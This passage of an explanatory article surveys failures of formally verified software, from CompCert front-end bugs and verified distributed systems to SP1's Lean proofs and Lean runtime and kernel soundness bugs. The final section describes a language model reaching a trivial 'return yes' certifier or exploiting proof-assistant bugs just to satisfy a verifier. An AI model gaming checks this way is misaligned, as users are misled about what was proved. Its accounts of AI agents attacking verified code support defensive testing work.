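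Developers can extract the samplers from Lean and use them directly in production. AWS uses SampCert in AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy, which lets customers run database queries on data they share with one another. AWS says these queries can be about advertising campaigns, investment decisions or clinical research, for example. The service hides each person's contribution to the results. AWS tells customers that they need no experience with differential privacy, and those without it are unlikely to examine the noise generator themselves.

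| | Certigrad | SampCert |
|---|---|---|
| What has a machine-checked proof | sampled gradients average to the true gradient | noise samplers and rules for differential privacy |
| Arithmetic | real numbers in the proof, floating point in the running program | discrete noise, so no rounding of the noise |
| Mathematics | largely assumed as axioms | largely taken from mathlib, with proofs |
| Random draws from a normal distribution | assumed to be correct | proved for the discrete version |
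| Deployment | experiment with an autoencoder | AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy |

SampCert's task made it easier to avoid floating point. A privacy tool adds noise that makes its answers inexact anyway, so it loses little by switching to whole-number noise. Avoiding floating point is harder for developers of a training program, which depends on functions such as eˣ and on fast matrix multiplication.

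### What a verified sampler leaves open

The Lean proofs cover the samplers as defined in Lean, so AWS's customers also depend on the code extraction step, the compiler and the source of random bits.

The noise must also be large enough to hide how much one person can change the answer. Mironov gives an example in which a program adds up 2³⁰ + 1 numbers and each person can change one of them by at most 1, so the exact total can also change by at most 1. In double precision, however, raising the first number by 1 changes the computed total by 129 if that number is 2³⁰ and all the others are −2⁻²³. The computer subtracts the small numbers correctly from 2³⁰, but when the first number is 2³⁰ + 1, each subtraction rounds back to 2³⁰ + 1. Even a perfect sampler would not hide a change of 129 if it added noise for a change of 1.

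Running time can leak information too, and Jin and colleagues studied timing attacks as well as floating-point ones. A sampler that flips coins until one lands tails takes a varying amount of time. If larger noise takes longer to generate, someone who can time the program precisely can estimate the noise and subtract it from the published answer. A proof about output probabilities does not rule this out, because running time is not part of the output.

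## Where verified software has still failed

Researchers outside machine learning have spent years looking for bugs in verified compilers, servers and proof assistants. Nearly all the bugs they found were in the trusted base, either in the specification or in parts that no proof covered.

### A compiler with unverified parts

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into wrong machine code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to look for such faults. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the others, its compiler was probably at fault. Csmith has to avoid operations whose result the C standard leaves open, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, because two correct compilers may treat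 them differently.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

Six of CompCert's bugs produced wrong code, and all six were in its front end, which the proof did not cover. One test program checked whether −1 is at most (1 && x), an expression that can only be 0 or 1. The comparison is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false, apparently because it compared the numbers as unsigned integers, which turns −1 into a large positive number.

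Two further bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit into the 16 bits available for it. The model omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected it, so users would have seen an error message instead of a wrong result.

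Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs in its verified optimisation stages, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding stages. However, their test generator, Csmith, did not produce floating-point code at the time, so the result is weak evidence about how CompCert compiles numerical programs such as certifiers.

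Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to part of the front end, including the conversions between integer types. A verified compiler also restricts the choice of language. CompCert accepts a large subset of C, and CakeML, which compiles the checker for binarized networks, accepts its own dialect of the programming language ML. Neither can compile a verifier like α,β-CROWN, which runs on PyTorch and CUDA.

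### The code around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. IronFleet's developers had verified it in Dafny, and the developers of Verdi and Chapar had used Coq, now called Rocq. The researchers read the code, wrote tests and simulated faults in the network and the disk. They found 16 bugs:

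| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | A line break inside one request made the server execute a second command |
| Disk code | 3 | The server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Resource limits | 3 | The server ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen 500,000 requests behind |
| Specification | 2 | A server that executes the same request twice would still pass verification |
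| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted every program, including false ones |

The first three rows make up what Fonseca and colleagues call the *shim layer*, the unverified code and libraries that connect a verified program to the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. The stack overflow occurred in OCaml code that Coq had generated from verified code. The proof was still valid because it covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

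Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols themselves, the rules by which the servers agree on their data. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The counts come from different methods and very different systems, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly.

The Dafny certifier and Marabou's checker also have a shim layer, since unproved code reads the weights or the certificate from a file. Fonseca and colleagues propose testing the shim layer separately. Their testing toolkit, PK, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It needs to cover only a few hundred lines per system, because the bugs were concentrated at the border between verified and unverified code. Its tests cannot show that this code is correct, but extending the proofs to it would take much more work.

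### Verification tools that wrongly report success

Dafny passes its logical conditions to a program called Boogie, which calls the solver Z3. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, read Dafny's text output to find out whether the proof had succeeded. If Z3 crashed, Dafny first printed its usual summary, which did not count the crash as an error, and then a line about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so whenever Z3 crashed, it accepted and compiled any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

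This could happen in practice because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. Boogie had a similar fault. If a user interrupted a proof on Linux or macOS, Dafny reported that it had found no errors. The developers have fixed all three bugs.

None of these bugs was in the code that does the logical reasoning. This is only weak evidence that the reasoning code is correct, since Fonseca and colleagues did not set out to test it. Solvers do have bugs in their reasoning code. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in cvc5 could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. Marabou's checker can also pass difficult cases to cvc5, but those cases involve ordinary linear arithmetic, not the finite fields in which this bug occurred.

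A simple precaution is to check, on the machine that builds the final product, that the tools reject a program they must reject, such as one that asserts that 0 equals 1. Such tests exposed the faults in NuBuild and the Z3 package, but not the one in Boogie. A more thorough remedy is to prove the tools themselves correct. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* takes this approach for the generator of logical conditions and the compiler, but users must still trust Z3.

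### A true theorem about a faulty circuit

SP1 Hypercube, made by the company Succinct, runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, so others can check the result without repeating the computation. It executes programs written for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. For each step, it fills a row of a table with numbers, which must satisfy a set of equations called the *constraints*.

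In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 RISC-V instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation, explains what they had proved and what they had missed. In simplified form, the theorem for each instruction is

constraints hold for the row ⟹ SP1's next state = the next state in the official RISC-V model.

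This is a soundness theorem. If it holds, no incorrect execution of that instruction can satisfy the constraints. It does not imply the converse, that every correct execution satisfies them.

The bug was in JALR, an instruction that jumps to an address obtained by adding two numbers. The standard requires the processor to set the last bit of the sum to 0. If the sum is 1001, for example, the program should jump to 1000. SP1 left out this step and then checked whether the sum was divisible by 4. Since 1001 is not, SP1 could not prove a valid execution, and in tests its prover crashed. An attacker might use such a program to disable a proving service, but could not use it to prove a false result.

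The Lean theorem for JALR also assumes that the sum is divisible by 4 before any bit is cleared, which excludes exactly the inputs on which SP1 fails. According to a comment in the source code, this assumption can be proved from the constraints in a newer version of SP1. Proving it would not have revealed the bug, because the constraints reject an odd sum and the theorem covers only rows that they accept. To find the bug by proof, the developers would have needed to prove the converse, that the constraints accept every correct execution, and that proof would also have to cover the code that fills in the table.

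An ordinary test found the JALR bug instead. SP1 failed two of the 64 relevant tests in the RISC-V organisation's test suite for processors. One was for JALR, which Succinct corrected in its next release. The other was for FENCE, an instruction that SP1 has never supported and that was not among the 62 instructions in the announcement.

### Theorems that cover less than they seem to

After the discovery, Alex Hicks used a language model to go through the remaining theorems. He gave it the JALR problem as an example and had it list every theorem with its assumptions, then judge whether they made sense for RISC-V. According to Gunton, 51 of the 62 instructions have a complete and correct proof. The other 11 fall short in different ways:

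| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| JALR | an assumption excludes valid inputs |
| SLTI | two assumptions contradict each other |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | no theorem |
| LB, LBU | unfinished proof |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | unfinished proof of the wrong specification |

The SLTI instruction compares a number with a constant. Its theorem assumed that a certain entry in the row was 1, but a line copied from the section on a related instruction also required that entry to be 0. No row meets both conditions, so the theorem was *vacuously true*, meaning that it held whatever the circuit did. Lean accepted it without a warning because anything follows from a contradiction. The circuit was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone removed the extra assumption. Until then, a later change could have broken the instruction without any proof failing.

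The last row of the table has a different fault. LH loads two bytes from memory and LW loads four, but both specifications described an instruction that loads one. A finished proof would have shown only that the circuits matched these incorrect specifications.

The developers had also assumed four axioms. Two state that a memory-protection check always succeeds, which the developers assumed because Lean reached its computation limit while evaluating the loop inside the check. Gunton considers these two true, since SP1 runs only in the mode where the standard allows every access that no rule forbids, and SP1 sets up no such rules. Lean can automatically list the axioms behind a theorem, but only someone who knows the processor standard can judge them.

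People can also test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. One specification bug in the table by Fonseca and colleagues concerned repeated requests. If a reply gets lost, the client resends its request, and the server should not execute it twice. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification did not require it. The researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and Dafny still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not regard it as a bug, and they added a comment to the code.

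The researchers then wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the proof still succeeds. For three functions they selected, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing requirement. Each attempt reruns the verifier, so the method takes a lot of computing time unless a developer narrows the search.

### Bugs in Lean's runtime

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had an AI agent attack the program over a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up when it learned that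 the code was verified.

The agent ran the program about 105.8 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it. The first was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. The reader used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

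The second was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it also needs room for some bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, the result wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it is therefore

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 − 2⁶⁴ = 23.

Lean's runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read far more data into them, overwriting the memory after them. In Lean's logic, natural numbers have no upper limit and arrays cannot overflow, so a proof about a Lean program cannot reveal this bug. Lean's developers fixed it in April in version 4.29.1, which makes the program stop with an out-of-memory error instead (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.29.1*, 2026).

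TorchLean's checkers also rely on this runtime when they run as compiled programs. Lean can also mislead its users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem with Lean's usual checkmarks next to it. A bug in a function that splits strings caused this. Trail of Bits stress that the kernel's soundness was not at issue, but someone who looks only at the checkmarks would not know that the proof was invalid.

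### False theorems that the kernel accepted

If a bug in the kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement, that statement can be used to prove anything, just as a false axiom can. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which reports on a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, describes such bugs as rare but not unheard of. In the summer of 2026, people found several within a few weeks.

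On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The proof had no gaps or added axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction.

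Lean treats a proof as an object whose type is the theorem, so checking a proof means checking types. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that, in certain nested type definitions, the kernel did not check whether an operation that extracts a field from a structure was being applied to the right kind of structure. An attacker could build on this to make the kernel treat an object of one type as if it had another, and so accept a "proof" of an unprovable statement. Brossard used the bug to prove 0 = 1 with the strictest checks switched on. Lean again reported that the proof depended on no axioms, so reviewing the axioms would not have revealed the bug.

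The two programs did not share the fault. Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A second checker is still useful against honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to hit a bug in each of two separate programs. But someone trying to get a false proof past both needs to find only one bug in each.

The developers had a first fix for the kernel one hour after the report, according to an account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes date the corrected version to the same day, but Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix.

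Six days earlier, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three more that OpenAI reported after testing Lean with AI. Other proof assistants have had such bugs, including Isabelle, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

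The bug Hulin found required a hostile program to run in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof, but the Collatz bug did. A user who receives proofs from strangers therefore has to run comparator together with an up-to-date external checker. This takes some extra computing time and adds a second program to maintain. Previously accepted proofs also need to be rechecked with the corrected kernel, which Brossard recommends for security-critical work.

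### Proving the checkers correct

Another remedy is to verify the proof checker, as was done for Marabou's checker and cake_xlrup-BNN. *Keel* (2026) directly compares a verified checker with an unverified one. Linux lets users load small programs, called BPF programs, into the core of the operating system. In one design, the user supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. Keel is a checker for such proofs and has been proved sound, while the checker of an earlier system, BCF, has not.

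Keel's developers randomly altered about 64 million certificates and ran both checkers on them. Keel, the verified checker, never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same tests exposed at least five bugs in BCF's checker. Three bugs allowed a certificate to make BCF's checker read from an invalid address, which is a serious fault inside an operating system. The smallest such certificate was 180 bytes long. Comparing the two checkers also made it easier to find errors in BCF's. Whenever BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF's checker was wrong or the step was valid but Keel does not support it, so the developers examined each of these steps by hand.

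Keel was tested even though it had a proof, because the proof is about a mathematical model of its C code. The tests ran the real code, compiled with an ordinary compiler. Such tests can find errors in a proof's assumptions but add nothing to the proof itself.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* explains that even a checker without any bugs leaves its users with one assumption, that the logical theory behind the proof is consistent. Suppose the theory proves that a program never breaks a certain rule, but the program does break it on some input after some number of steps. Running the program that far is a finite calculation, so the theory can also prove that the rule is broken, and it contradicts itself. For an established logic, inconsistency is a much smaller risk than a bug in the program that implements it.

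### Proofs written by AI

Language models are reducing the effort of writing proofs, which has been the main obstacle to verifying larger tools. Murray developed the ideas for his floating-point certifier in discussion with AI tools, first as informal mathematics and then as Rocq proofs. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, February 2026) describes experiments that Stérin ran with Yannick Forster. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq development without human help, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals.

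Writing verified programs is harder. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, described in the first section, Gemini-3 Flash failed on most of the textbook algorithms even in Dafny. These results are not directly comparable with Stérin's, because the models and tasks differ. In Stérin's main test, people had already chosen the definitions, broken the problem into lemmas and shown that every lemma was provable. The model's training data may also have included some of the original proofs.

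As with any machine-checked proof, nobody has to read an AI-written one to rely on it, because the kernel rejects it if the model has made a mistake. But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the theorem statement in the file. It cannot check whether that statement is what the user wanted to prove, so Murray had to audit the statements himself.

A small error in a statement can be enough to make it worthless. Suppose that someone asks a language model for a certifier and mistypes the precondition:

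```
method Certify(y, ε, L) returns (answer)
  requires  ε < 0          // should be ε ≥ 0
  ensures   if answer is yes, the output is robust at ε
{
  return yes;
}
```

No distance is negative, so if ε is below 0, no input lies within ε of the original and every output counts as robust. The program meets its specification but checks nothing. Dafny would reject a call from verified code with ε = 0.3, which would reveal the mistake, but it does not check calls from unverified code that reads ε from a file, so every output gets a certificate. One way to test a specification is therefore to write a small verified program that uses it.

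Some weak specifications look reasonable. The lean-zip theorem that decompression reverses compression would also be true of two programs that copy their input unchanged. Its developers proved more than this, but a reader who saw only that theorem could not tell whether the program compresses anything. In Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, a test was supposed to confirm that a user who can see a post can also see its photo. By mistake, it checked for the post again instead of the photo, and the post was always there at that point.

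Lean's arithmetic can also lead to mistakes, because every operation must return some value. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who wants to require that a value stays within a limit might write "limit − value ≥ 0", which is true of any two natural numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) presents programs that search Lean statements for such problems, including division by zero and contradictory assumptions. On one benchmark, they raised 427 warnings. A language model then reduced these to 277 without losing any confirmed fault, but a person still has to check the remaining warnings.

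Such errors matter more when an AI system writes the code. Fonseca and colleagues observe that verified code can violate the intended property only if it contains a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching one. A human programmer who overlooked the mistyped precondition above would probably have written the real margin check anyway. A language model that keeps trying versions until the verifier accepts one may arrive at "return yes" because it is the easiest program to prove. A model may also exploit bugs in the proof assistant. After the Collatz case, de Moura said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted by Brossard).

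In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) advised on what to look for in AI-written proofs. He warned about contradictory variables declared before a theorem, the same fault that later turned up by accident in the SLTI proof. He did not rule out axioms altogether, but thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust. He wrote then that models had rarely exploited such tricks.

There is less text to audit if the specification already exists. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes verifying production cryptographic code this way. Existing tools translate the code from Rust into Lean, public libraries supply the mathematical definitions, and AI systems search for the proofs. Other projects use the same definitions, so more people could notice a mistake in them. Users still have to trust the translation and read the theorems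 that connect the code to the libraries.
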